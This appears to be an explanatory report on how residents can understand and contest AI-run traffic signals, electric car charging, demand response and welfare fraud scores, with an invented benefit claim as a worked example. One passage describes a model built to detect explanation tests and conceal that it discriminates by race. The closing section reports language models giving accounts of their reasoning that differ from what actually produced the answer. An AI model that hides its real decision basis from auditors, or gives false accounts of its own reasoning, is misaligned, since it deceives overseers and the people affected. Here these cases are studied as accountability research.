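# Keeping AI-managed infrastructure understandable and contestable for the people who depend on it

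## How AI runs traffic, energy and benefits

Cities, electricity companies and welfare agencies use software to make large numbers of routine decisions, such as how long a traffic light stays green, how fast a parked car charges and which benefit claims an investigator opens. Vendors and newspapers tend to call all of this software artificial intelligence (AI), although much of it consists of rules that an engineer or civil servant wrote by hand. The people affected can rarely see how the software reached a decision, and often have no obvious place to object. In this report, a "resident" is anyone in that position who cannot practically opt out, whether a driver, household or claimant. The "operator" is the public body or company that runs the system and is accountable for it.

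### A red light on a side street

Traffic engineers group the movements through a junction into phases, which *SymLight* (Liao, Mei and Zhang, 2025) defines as green-light arrangements that each let a particular set of movements proceed. Two phases conflict when their paths cross (Ault, Hanna and Sharon, *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy*, 2020), and a controller may never show green to both. A driver can therefore be held at a red light while a conflicting phase gives green to an empty main road.

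How soon a traffic light changes depends on the type of control. A fixed-time signal repeats a set cycle. According to the US Federal Highway Administration, most such signals hold several timing plans for different periods of the day, but within each period the cycle repeats regardless of who is waiting. An actuated signal uses detectors. When a car arrives on the side street, a hand-written rule ends the green on the main road once traffic there thins out or a time limit expires. Adaptive systems keep recalculating the timings across a whole network of signals, using detector data and a model of traffic flow, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026). SCATS and SCOOT, two widely used products, work this way.

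A newer approach, reinforcement learning, replaces the engineer's rule with trial and error. Kwesiga and colleagues built such a controller for a simulated four-way junction. It is a neural network, a chain of simple arithmetic units with adjustable connection strengths, or weights. At each decision the network receives the number of vehicles in every lane and the time the current green has lasted, and it returns a probability for each of eight pairs of compatible phases. A hand-written filter blocks any pair that would break the safety timings. The simulator then runs the traffic forward and computes a score:

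$$r_t = -\sum_{v} \frac{d_v^t}{d_{\max}}$$

Here $d_v^t$ is the delay of vehicle $v$ at time $t$, and $d_{\max}$ is a fixed ceiling of 300 seconds used to scale the delays. More delay means a lower score. Over many simulated episodes, training adjusts the network's weights so that choices with better consequences become more likely. Nobody writes down a rule such as "end the green when four cars are waiting". If the network behaves as though it follows one, that rule is spread across tens of thousands of weights.

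In simulation, the learned controller cut average delay by 11 to 32 percent compared with an optimized actuated signal, depending on the traffic movement. A version trained on a single pattern of journeys did worse when that pattern changed substantially, but one trained on varied patterns still performed well.

### A car on charge, a thermostat in August

When many drivers plug in their electric cars at six in the evening, the country usually has enough energy, but the local cables may not be able to deliver it all at once. *Tensions in transparent urban AI* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual remedy, smart charging, in which software sets the time and speed of each charge according to grid capacity, demand and the supply of renewable power. Amsterdam's Flexpower system, for instance, speeds up charging when solar energy is plentiful and slows it around the evening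 peak.

Suppose six electric cars on one street could each charge at 11 kilowatts, but the cable has only 40 to spare. The software can give every car about 6.7 kilowatts. It can also charge the first three arrivals at full speed, give the fourth the remaining 7 kilowatts and leave the last two with nothing. A third option is to put shared cars ahead of private ones, as Dutch designers did in a speculative prototype. All three options protect the cable equally well, but they differ in which drivers get less power than they want. Alfrink and colleagues point out that two cars on the same charge point may charge at different speeds, and that some neighborhoods may end up with less electricity than others.

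Remote thermostat control extends the same rationing to homes. It is a form of demand response, which the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* defines as a change in customers' normal electricity use in response to prices or incentive payments. In a typical program, a household signs up in return for a credit on its bill. On a hot afternoon, the utility raises the thermostat's target by a few degrees so that the air conditioner runs less. Thousands of these reductions together mean the utility doesn't have to start up another power station.

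### A benefit claim

Welfare agencies use two different kinds of software, and public debate often confuses them. One kind is the coded eligibility rule, which translates a line of law into code. For example, a benefit might pay 600 a month, less half of any earnings above 200. A claimant who earns 500 should receive 450, and can check this by hand. If the payment is wrong, either the earnings on file are wrong or the program does not match the law. Such rules can do great harm at scale. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against claimants by averaging their annual income, which takes only arithmetic.

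A risk score measures how closely a claim resembles past claims that contained errors or fraud, so a claimant can satisfy every eligibility rule and still score high. To produce the scores, the agency trains a statistical model on its records of past investigations to find features associated with errors or fraud. The model then scores every current claim, and investigators open the files with the highest scores. If investigators used to look harder at one group, they will have found more errors there, and the model will keep giving that group's claims higher scores, which leads to more investigations of the same group.

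Both kinds of software produce individual decisions, which are outputs about one identifiable person, such as a refusal or a fine. These decisions depend on system settings, the rules, weights and targets that affect many people at once. Examples of settings include the score above which a claim goes to an investigator, the length of a green light and the order in which cars charge.

### Rules, learned models and agents

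Systems labelled "AI" differ in ways that matter to anyone who wants to know why something happened. Mirjalili (2026), in *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, reports that the City of Moreton Bay in Queensland will trial Australia's first traffic light system powered by AI. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as AI, since Sydney's road authority developed the SCATS traffic control system decades ago. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes a controller that simulates traffic up to ten times a second and picks the best signal plan from a permitted list, which an engineer can at least read.

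Alfrink and colleagues identify three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, the observer's lack of technical skill, and the technical properties of the system. Hand-written rules are opaque mainly for the first two reasons. The operator may never have published them, or they may fill thousands of pages of code, but someone with access and patience can work out what they do.

With a learned model, access is not enough. The operator can hold every weight in the network and still not know why the light stayed red. Liao and colleagues observe that traffic engineers struggle to check or repair what such a controller has learned, and that authorities struggle to justify its decisions. (Researchers have also built learned controllers with short, readable formulas, and what those cost in performance is a separate matter.)

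Language-model agents are programs built around a model that has learned from large amounts of text. They can take in a description of the traffic, plan a response, issue commands and write out a reason. A resident may get a fluent explanation but not know whether to believe it, since the text need not reflect what produced the decision. Liao and colleagues warn that the accuracy and consistency of such reasoning can vary. The opacity of these agents seems easier to overlook than that of the other systems.

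### How far each has spread

Most American junctions still run on hand-written rules. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* (2025) summarizes a 2023 survey in which 98 percent of state highway districts and 94 percent of local agencies with signals had detectors of some kind. Only 36 percent of the districts and 21 percent of the local agencies used adaptive control, and most of those used it at fewer than a quarter of their intersections. Kwesiga and colleagues call actuated control the prevailing practice.

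Learned control of traffic signals remains rare. In 2022, Chen, Fang and Sadeh wrote in *The Real Deal* that controllers based on reinforcement learning "have never been deployed". The clearest live case since then concerns speed limits. In March 2024, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues put 67 learned controllers in charge of the speed signs on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville (*Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, 2025). The system made about 35 million decisions over six months. Hand-written safety guards could override it, but up to 98 percent of the time they did not.

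So few signals use AI partly because it is hard to move a controller from a simulator to the street. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in one simulated environment and moved them to another that stood in for the real road, changing one thing at a time: what the sensors detected, how quickly a command took effect, how drivers behaved, or what the agency wanted to achieve. Every kind of mismatch worsened performance, and slow execution of commands worsened it most. The researchers found remedies for slow execution that worked across their test networks, but remedies for the other mismatches could help on one network and fail on another.

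Agents based on language models now manage traffic signals too. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that manages signals affecting more than 55,000 drivers a day and has halved the operators' workload. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that a large model produces about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds for junctions in Beijing's Haidian district. By August, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026), a group of five software agents was diagnosing congestion, drawing up new timings and applying them at 62 junctions in Chaoyang district. Police officers used to watch the trouble spots there and change the signals by hand when necessary.

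In other cities, AI recommends changes to existing traffic signal timing plans, and city engineers decide whether to apply them. Google's Green Light works this way in 18 cities, according to *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). Vancouver began a pilot of the service in July 2026, as Daily Hive reports in *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*.

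Advanced electricity meters are common in the United States, but far fewer households let anyone act on the data. FERC counts 128.4 million of these meters at the end of 2023, or 76.8 percent of all meters. They record consumption at least hourly, so a utility can measure who cut back and when. Parks Associates' *Next-Gen Demand Response* (2025) estimates that about four million households with smart thermostats take part in demand response. *You, Too, Can Be a Virtual Power Plant!* (Berelson, Sloan and Smith, 2026) puts participation of every kind below 7 percent of households. In a survey it cites, 29 percent of customers objected that they did not want someone controlling their things. None of these figures separates learned models from simple timers and price thresholds, and either can be used to ration electricity.

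Uses of AI are hardest to count in the benefits sector. New traffic signal controllers and energy meters are visible, but a fraud department can use a risk score for years without any outward sign. The claimant sees only a letter asking for more documents.

### Why a resident is not a customer

Someone who dislikes a film recommendation can ignore it or cancel the subscription. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit", and he called complaining to change things "voice". Alfrink and colleagues argue that exit is a poor answer for public systems, because their users are also citizens and should have a say in how the systems work. Leaving is also often impossible. Drivers cannot switch to a competitor's traffic lights, and claimants who need a benefit cannot apply to another state for it.

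Demand response fits this description less well, since a household can decline to join. FERC describes a 2025 Colorado law that requires utilities to tell customers they may refuse an advanced meter. But a household that declines a thermostat program is still subject to the order in which the operator cuts power if supply runs short. Some households also have less choice than others. Berelson and colleagues note that renters often cannot install the devices and so miss the payments. Voluntary programs are probably the mildest case, while public charge points and power cuts fit the description much better.

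The resource is also shared, so giving one person more can leave others with less. If the driver on the side street gets a longer green light, people on the main road wait longer, though they had no part in the complaint. Charging one car faster slows the charging of another. This applies less directly to benefits, since paying one person correctly need not reduce anyone else's payment, but investigators' time is limited, so moving one file up the list moves another down.

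Finally, technical settings put policy into effect, whether or not anyone intended them to. Mirjalili imagines a junction near a school at half past eight, with a line of cars, a full bus, a cyclist and children waiting to cross, and asks whose time matters most. The scoring formula that Kwesiga and colleagues used adds up delay per vehicle, so a bus with forty passengers counts the same as a car with one, and a child waiting to cross isn't counted. That is a reasonable simplification for an experiment, and Al Rafi and colleagues also leave pedestrians to later work, but on a real street it would be a transport policy. An engineer can't avoid the choice by leaving a group out of the formula, because that sets the group's weight at zero.

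Should operators build the systems that run traffic, energy and benefits so that residents can understand and contest both individual decisions and system settings, even when doing so makes the systems less efficient? Efficiency here means shorter travel times on the roads, lower energy costs on the grid, and, in benefits, faster claims processing and lower administrative costs.

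## What legibility means and who does the reading

Residents who want to understand a system are asking for it to be legible. The political scientist James C. Scott popularized the word in almost the opposite sense in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which describes how governments learned to read their people. Officials of premodern states, Scott writes, knew very little about who their subjects were, what land they held or what it yielded, so they taxed and conscripted clumsily. States responded by requiring permanent surnames, standardizing weights and measures, and mapping who owned each field. These reforms replaced customs that local people understood with categories that officials could count from a distance. Scott compares the result to a modern beehive, where the arrangement of the frames lets the keeper inspect the colony and take just enough honey.

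### A forest made for counting

Scott's main example is the forestry science that grew up in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. The treasury cared about one number, the annual revenue that a forest's timber could bring in. To estimate it, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of colored nails, one color for each of five sizes of tree. They walked side by side and put a nail in every tree, then counted the trees of each size by subtracting the leftover nails from the number they had started with. Mathematicians worked out how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained, and foresters could then estimate the timber in the whole forest.

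Foresters then changed the forest to match the simplified version on paper. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species (often to one), and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. They favored Norway spruce, which grows fast and sells well. Peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines that the old woods had supplied, but the first crop of timber, which could take eighty years to mature, was a great commercial success.

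The second crop grew much less well. Scott quotes a forester's estimate that pure spruce lost 20 to 30 percent of its production over two or three generations. The first spruces had apparently lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up, and the foresters had cleared away much of what renewed it. They later put up nest boxes for birds that had lost their hollow trees, and raised ant colonies for local schoolchildren to look after.

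Scott thinks social planning goes wrong in a similar way, because it leaves out what he calls metis, a Greek word for the practical knowledge that people get from long experience in one place. According to one legend, a Native American named Squanto told European settlers to plant corn when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. An almanac that gives a fixed date will be wrong for some valleys and hillsides, while oak leaves grow when spring reaches each place. A harbor pilot has the same kind of knowledge, which is why the captain of a large ship hands over control near port. Formal schemes depend on such knowledge but cannot produce it, which is why workers can slow a factory down without striking by following every written rule.

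Scott does not treat simplification as harmful in itself. The same records that help a government conscript people also help it run public-health programs and relieve the poor. Disasters such as Soviet collectivization also required an overconfident faith in scientific planning (which Scott calls high modernism), a state willing to force its plans through, and a society too weak to resist. The last condition matters for AI-managed services because it concerns whether the people who depend on them can contest decisions.

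### A city that residents can read

Kevin Lynch used the word "legibility" in *The Image of the City* (1960) for a quality that benefits the people who live in a place. He studied how residents of Boston, Jersey City and Los Angeles pictured their cities. In a legible city, people can easily recognize the districts, landmarks and paths and fit them into an overall pattern. They can also learn to get around a confusing city, but with more effort and less certainty.

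For Lynch, a good mental picture need not be accurate, as long as it is "good enough to get one home". It should be easy to read and share, and it should include spare clues, because a driver who relies on a single blinking light to find a turn is lost when the power fails. Lynch also wanted the picture to have blank spaces that people could fill in for themselves, and worried that a place ordered down to the last detail would leave no room for new uses. By this standard, a driver might need to know only that the side street always gets its turn within two minutes and where to report it when that doesn't happen, and does not need the weights of a neural network.

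Whether a place is legible depends on who is looking. Scott describes Bruges in about 1500 as a tangle of lanes that would have been familiar to anyone who grew up there but baffling to a visiting trader. In Chicago's grid, a newcomer or a police officer can find any address, so local knowledge gives residents little advantage. The grid looks most orderly from above, but Scott warns that this is little evidence of how well it works for people in the street. It can still serve residents as well as outsiders, since residents also find numbered streets convenient.

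### Reading the operator

The demand that residents be able to understand AI-managed services reverses the direction of Scott's legibility, since here the people read the institution. Legibility in this sense is how much affected people can find out about what a system does to them and why. This is close to Lynch's idea, but a resident can learn a city by walking around it, while the software behind a benefit decision is out of sight and may change overnight.

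Digital systems have made residents much more legible, in Scott's sense, without becoming much more legible to them. An advanced electricity meter shows the utility a household's hourly power use, but it doesn't show the household its place in the order of power cuts. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) traces this imbalance to a change in how institutions sort people. Old bureaucracies used a few crude categories that everyone knew about, whereas machine learning produces many narrow categories that are constantly updated and mostly hidden.

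Farrell and Fourcade use American credit as their example. Until the 1970s, lenders openly used traits such as race, sex and marital status, and refused loans across whole neighborhoods, most of them poor and Black, a practice known as redlining. Anyone could see the discrimination on a map. After the law banned such categories, lenders turned to individual scores, and some later models drew on weak signals such as the average battery level of the applicant's phone. Racial disparities remained, but they became harder to see and to organize against. Farrell and Fourcade reason that people must know that a category exists before they can dispute it or join with others in it. Fraud scores raise the same problem, because two neighbors may both be investigated for having recently moved house without ever learning that they have this in common.

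Residents also need to know what the system can detect about them. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) applies Scott's idea to software, calling a fact legible to a system if the system can detect, represent or process it. A music service records which song someone plays but cannot detect whether that person is working or having friends over. The traffic controller that Kwesiga and colleagues built cannot detect a child at the curb. A parent may find that more useful to know than how the network weighs one lane against another.

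### To whom, about what and when

Calling a system legible means little without specifying who can read it. The reader might be a resident, an expert helper such as a welfare adviser, an auditor who inspects the system on the public's behalf, or the operator's own staff. Thousands of pages of eligibility code may be clear to an adviser with time and training but useless to a claimant. In Scott's account, a stranger in Bruges needed a local guide. Claimants may also need a guide, which is acceptable if good ones are available for free. If only an auditor can read the system, residents have to trust the auditor's account of what it does.

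Which part of the system they can read also matters. The top two levels are system settings, namely the operator's goals and the rules that turn those goals into action. The next level is the decisions that affect individual people, and the last is the results that build up over many decisions. The table gives hypothetical examples.

| Layer | Traffic signal | Car charging | Benefit fraud score |
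|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Least delay per vehicle, or per person | Protect the cable and charge as many cars as possible | Recover the most money per hour of investigation |
| Rules | No side street waits more than two minutes | Equal shares, or first come, first served | Which facts raise a score, and the score that triggers an investigation |
| Single decisions | Why this driver waited through two cycles | Why this car got 7 kilowatts and the next one got 11 | Why an investigator opened this file |
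| Results | Average wait by street, for drivers and pedestrians | Energy delivered to each neighborhood | Share of investigations that found an error, by group |

An operator can make one layer legible and leave the others opaque. It could publish the goals and results of a neural network whose rules nobody can read, or explain every decision to the person concerned without ever saying what the system is for. A claimant who learns that a change of address triggered an investigation still does not know whether investigators open files on people like her twice as often as files on others. She could learn that from the system's results, but not which document to send.

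The use of information also depends on when people get it. Before a decision, it lets them plan. For example, a driver who knows that charging slows down between five and eight can set the car to start at nine. Afterwards, it mainly helps them check what happened and object. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) emphasizes the first use, arguing that people must be able to "recognize, anticipate, and navigate" the way they are governed. This requires stability, because people can't learn rules that keep changing. A model that the operator retrains every month is therefore a problem even if each version is clearly described.

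*Lecture I: Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) suggests why people could once expect to know the rules in advance. A government that relies on people to obey the law has to tell them what it is, and they can then also criticize it, break it openly and invite others to join them. The lecture imagines a city called Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers have made it impossible to break the rules, so its rulers don't need to tell anyone what the rules are.

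Smart charging can already limit the current to a car without the driver knowing about the limit, because the driver cannot disobey it. A red light works only if drivers know what it means and choose to stop, but the rule that sets its timing works whether or not they know it. Laws had to be published so that people could follow them. Operators of these systems no longer have that practical reason to publish their rules, so residents will probably have to demand that they do.

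### What stands in the reader's way

Alfrink and colleagues' three sources of opacity match those the sociologist Jenna Burrell set out in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). Each source blocks different readers and calls for a different remedy.

Secrecy prevents residents and their helpers from seeing the material, while the operator's staff can see everything. The operator can end the secrecy by publishing the material or, if publication would do harm, by letting an auditor see it.

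Most residents lack technical literacy, though trained advisers have it. Publishing source code doesn't help these residents, but plain descriptions and affordable advisers do.

Learned models can be too complex for anyone to understand, including, as Farrell and Fourcade note, the specialists who designed them. An operator can either choose an interpretable model, whose whole rule a person can follow, or keep the opaque model and try to explain its outputs afterwards.

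Operators can also use complexity as an excuse. The operator chose a model that its own staff cannot read, and a responsible operator must have had grounds for thinking the model was good enough for the job. It can publish those grounds, the tests it ran and the alternatives it rejected, even if it cannot interpret the model's weights.

### Transparency, trust and usability

An operator is transparent when it releases information, but that information is legible only if the intended reader can find and use it. A city that posts a file of 40,000 network weights is being transparent, but its drivers learn nothing from the file. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* makes a similar distinction and proposes formats that people could learn to use over time: plain-language rulebooks, logs of every change, reasons tied to familiar standards, and regular public forums. Legibility can also require less disclosure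 than full transparency, since one accurate page may help a claimant more than the entire code.

People can trust a system for good or bad reasons. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites Tom Tyler's work on why people accept authority, which found that clear explanations, given in a neutral and respectful way, make people more willing to accept decisions they dislike. This is encouraging for supporters of legible systems, but it also means that an operator could gain acceptance for a bad rule by being polite about it. Legibility can also lower trust, sometimes rightly. A resident who learns that a traffic system counts a full bus as one vehicle may reasonably trust it less. Surveys of public trust are therefore a poor measure of whether people understand a system.

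Usability is how easily someone can operate a thing. A charge point with one button is very usable, and so is a thermostat program that takes two taps to join. But customers can use both without learning how the company will ration power in August. Good design can even keep the question from coming up, because people seldom ask how something works while it is working smoothly.

### Whether readable rules repeat the forester's mistake

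Scott's history also supports an argument against demanding legible AI. A rule that ordinary people can read has to be fairly short, so it can use only a few categories and must leave out local detail. The German forests, replanted in straight rows of spruce, show what can happen when planners remove detail to make something easier to survey. A learned model can take in far more of that detail. Residents who insist on a readable rule may therefore be repeating the planners' mistake.

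Farrell and Fourcade criticize high-tech modernism, but they partly support this objection. They accept that machine learning strips away much less information than bureaucracy did. It can fit people into narrower categories, adjust those categories as behavior changes, and pick up some knowledge that nobody has written down. Suppose traffic surges on a side street every Friday when prayers end at a mosque, except during school holidays. A learned controller with the right data might detect this pattern on its own. A rule such as "end the main road's green when four cars are waiting" could respond only after the queue had formed.

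Farrell later returned to the question in *High Modernism made our world*, a tribute published on his site, Programmable Mutter, after Scott died in 2024. He asks whether machine learning can capture tacit knowledge better than the old planners' formal rules could, and leaves the answer open. He writes that language models are neither the rule-based knowledge Scott criticized nor metis. He also quotes the economist Suresh Naidu, who thinks that a complex, technologically advanced society should not take Scott too seriously. Farrell presents this as a case for building a better high modernism. In *High-Tech Modernism*, Janeway (2023) replied to Farrell and Fourcade that their account needs to give more weight to the limits of machine learning as a way of analyzing data.

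Those limits weaken the objection, because a learned model simplifies too. It can learn only from the inputs someone chose to collect, and training pushes it toward whatever score someone chose to maximize. The foresters went wrong by managing a whole forest for one number. A controller trained to minimize vehicle delay also optimizes for one number, and does so more relentlessly than an engineer would. More data about cars will not make it account for pedestrians. It can also be fragile in the way a single-species forest is, as Kwesiga and colleagues found with their controller, although designers can reduce this fragility by training on more varied traffic.

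A second reply is that much of the missing knowledge, or metis, belongs to the city's residents, who know that the crossing floods or that the night shift at the hospital ends at seven. They can offer what they know only if they can tell what the system already takes into account. A readable rule leaves out a great deal, but people can see what it omits, as they can with the blank spaces in Lynch's mental map. Farrell credits Scott with a similar point about democracy, that it checks officials and also gives them information they would not otherwise get.

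Benefits are the clearest case. Suppose a claimant earned 26,000 in six months of work and claimed support for the other six, when she earned nothing. Averaging her income over the year, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did, gives 1,000 every two weeks, including the weeks when she earned nothing. The rule is simple, but crude and unfair. Once she knows it, though, she can use her payslips to prove the result wrong. A more sophisticated model that received only the annual total could not determine which months she worked, and its error would be harder for her to find.

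This reply holds only if someone will listen. Scott's peasants could see what they had lost to the new forests. Farrell and Fourcade make a similar point about high modernism in general, that the public noticed the failures but officials largely ignored its complaints. Americans could see redlining on a map for many years before the law stopped it. Readable rules make it possible to correct a system, but only if somebody also has the power to change it.

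The objection is strongest where sensors already record the relevant facts, conditions change by the second and people broadly agree on the goal. At a road junction, for example, residents can't give useful advice about the next green light, and forcing the controller to follow a short rule may throw away information that would have saved everyone time, though how much time depends on the rule. The reply is stronger where the person affected knows something important that is missing from the data and the decision can wait for a conversation, as with most benefit claims. Power cuts have features of both cases. Software can forecast the load on a cable better than any household can, but it may have no data showing that someone in the house depends on a ventilator.

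The objection that a short rule may lose detail applies to only one of the four layers. Publishing a system's goals or results loses no detail, because the model stays the same. Explaining a single decision need not change the model either, although the explanation may be unreliable if nobody can read the rule behind it. Operators can also keep the learned part inside limits that people can read. The speed-limit controllers near Nashville worked this way, and a city could guarantee pedestrians a maximum wait and let a network choose the timings within it. Residents then know the worst that can happen to them, which is valuable, but they learn little about an ordinary day, because the system may rarely reach those limits.

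Collecting the missing information has a drawback for residents too. A traffic system can count bus passengers, and a utility can spare ill people from power cuts, only if someone gathers that data. Scott points out that neighborhoods outsiders could not read gave their inhabitants some protection from the authorities. A household that registers a ventilator so that the company will cut its power last fills a gap in the rule, but it also tells the company about an illness.

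## What counts as an explanation

A claimant who asks why an investigator opened her file might receive the program's source code, the general rule it applies, a breakdown of her own score, a statement of what would have changed the outcome, or a letter giving an official's reasons. Agencies describe all five as explanations, but each gives her different information, and she may receive one and still not know what to object to.

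### One claim, five answers

In an invented example, Dana applies for housing support from an agency that gives every claim points for signs of error. Dana's claim has 7 points, the minimum that sends a claim to an investigator, and this delays the first payment by about three weeks.

The agency could start by publishing the source code:

```
score = 0
if count_addresses(claim, months=12) >= 2: score += 3
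if income_gap(claim) > 100: score += 4
if earnings_variation(claim) > 0.25: score += 2
if earlier_claim_closed_no_documents(claim): score += 2
if landlord_confirmed_rent(claim): score -= 2
investigate = (score >= 7)
```

Dana cannot read this, but a volunteer at an advice center can. The volunteer looks up `count_addresses` and finds that it treats every difference in spelling as a new address, so "Flat 2, 14 Mill Road" and "14/2 Mill Road" count as two homes. A summary of the rule would probably leave out this fault, and fixing the fault would help everyone it affects. But the code contains nothing about Dana, so the volunteer can't tell from it whether the fault raised her score.

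The general rule puts the same logic in plain language:

| Fact about the claim | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more addresses in the past year | +3 |
| Declared income differs from tax records by more than 100 a month | +4 |
| Earnings vary by more than a quarter from month to month | +2 |
| An earlier claim closed because documents were missing | +2 |
| The landlord has confirmed the rent | −2 |

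If Dana had seen this table before applying, she would have asked her landlord for a letter. She can also challenge it, for example by pointing out that people who work irregular shifts can't help having irregular earnings. But when she adds up her own points, she gets 4, because she has lived in one home all year, so the rule alone leaves her baffled.

Some agencies publish rules of this kind. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes how Amsterdam grants about 5 percent of applications for its self-employment benefit without involving an employee. The applicant's answers must match other records, and the applicant must expect to earn enough again within six months.

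A breakdown of Dana's own score would explain it. The breakdown would list 3 points for addresses, 2 for earnings and 2 for the earlier claim. She would see at once that the first item is wrong and could ask the agency to correct it. The breakdown would be exact because the score is just the sum of these numbers.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the outcome. The agency might tell Dana that with a letter from her landlord she would have scored 5, and no investigator would have opened her file. She can get the letter by Friday. But she would also have scored 5 with steady earnings or without the earlier closed claim, and 4 with a single address. The three smallest changes each lower her score by 2 points, so the agency has to choose which one to mention. If it picks the letter, Dana gets her money quickly, but the false address stays on her record and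 may cause the same trouble next year.

Finally, an official could write that the law requires the agency to confirm where claimants live, that its records show two addresses for Dana, and that she should send her tenancy agreement. Code, rules, breakdowns and counterfactuals all describe how a score came about. Only the official's letter gives a justification for acting on the score, and someone must then defend it. Dana can answer that the reason is false, or that moving house is poor evidence of anything. But an official can write such a letter after the fact and leave out the score that flagged the file.

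### When nobody can read the score

All five answers are easy to produce because the formula behind Dana's score is so simple. Suppose the agency replaces it with a model that adds up the outputs of 500 decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the claim. Publishing the model would mean publishing thousands of branches, which no short table could sum up. The agency can still offer a breakdown or a counterfactual, typically by altering Dana's data, running the model again and seeing how the score changes. These are post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output.

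In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that agencies should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions. She reasons that a simplified account of such a model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, the agency could replace the model with it. An account that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time misdescribes one case in ten, and the person affected cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

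Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. The main example comes from American courts, where a few if-then rules based on age, sex and past offenses predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that can draw on more than a hundred factors. When many different models fit a set of records about equally well, Rudin expects at least one of them to be simple.

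Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell start from what the person needs. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), they argue that people want to understand a decision, contest it or get a different result next time, and that they can do these things without knowing how the model works inside. In one of their examples, a rejected applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered applicant $x'$ that solves

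$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

where $f$ is the model, $y'$ the desired output and $x$ the real applicant. The first term penalizes alterations that fail to produce the desired output, and raising $\lambda$ makes that penalty heavier until the search finds one that succeeds. The second term, $d$, keeps the altered applicant close to the real one. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that factor usually varies among applicants, so that income does not dominate merely because it comes in large numbers.

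The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. A counterfactual of this kind is exact, and anyone with access to the model can check it by entering the altered data. Rudin's point about the one case in ten therefore applies to simplified copies of a model and to estimated breakdowns, but not to these counterfactuals. Their problem is the one Dana ran into, where many counterfactuals are true and the operator chooses which one to give. Some are also useless, such as telling a claimant that she would have passed if she were ten years younger. A claimant rarely has access to the model, so she has to take even a correct counterfactual on trust.

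Estimated breakdowns have a worse record. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how easily an operator could abuse two widely used methods of producing them. Both methods test a model on artificially altered records, many of which look unlike any real person. The researchers built a model that could spot these unrealistic records and judge them by an irrelevant factor, while judging real defendants by race alone. The explanation methods often named the irrelevant factor as the main influence and missed race, and LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

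Most agencies won't try to deceive anyone, but even an honest breakdown of the factors behind a decision can mislead. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared popular explanation methods on the same decisions and found that they often gave different answers about which factors mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between the answers. Dana would receive one breakdown and never learn that another method would have given her different reasons.

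People's trust does not show which explanation is right. Alfrink and colleagues cite experiments in which placebo explanations, which carry no real information, still raised trust. They also cite work showing that users usually cannot tell from an explanation alone whether a system's output is correct.

For welfare records, the evidence mostly favors Rudin. *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services* (Räz, 2025) uses Swiss administrative data to compare models that predict which jobseekers will stay unemployed for a long time. A readable type called an explainable boosting machine did nearly as well as the best opaque models. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, an advisory committee of the Dutch organization Algorithm Audit held that an agency selecting welfare recipients for checks must be able to explain the selection through the whole chain of decisions.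 The committee considered XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, too complex for that. An agency that wants an opaque model for this work should therefore have to show that a readable one failed.

### Asking a language model

Dana might prefer to ask a language model about the decision. The model can read the agency's code and answer questions she asks in her own words, at any hour and in her first language. How much she should trust the answer depends on whether the model is describing another program's decision or its own.

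If the points program made the decision, the assistant can check its answer against the program. A well-built assistant would run the scoring code on Dana's record, run it again with one address, and tell her that she scored 7 and should have scored 4. An assistant that has only the published rule must guess which facts applied. It might tell her that her earnings were the main reason, which would sound plausible and lead her to collect payslips needlessly.

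*AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, tested language models on the rules for food assistance and Medicaid in several American states. The models could help turn policy into working code, but only if they were given the right policy documents and people checked the results.

Giving a model the documents does not guarantee a faithful answer. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research tools that look up sources before they reply. Between 17 and 33 percent of the time, depending on the tool, the answer was false or cited a source that did not support it. Those products date from 2024 and the underlying models have improved a great deal, so the rate today is probably lower. But a citation that doesn't support the answer is particularly dangerous for claimants, because most people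 will not look up the rule it cites.

When a language model made the decision, its own account is weaker evidence. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). One path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had apparently learned to add and to explain addition separately.

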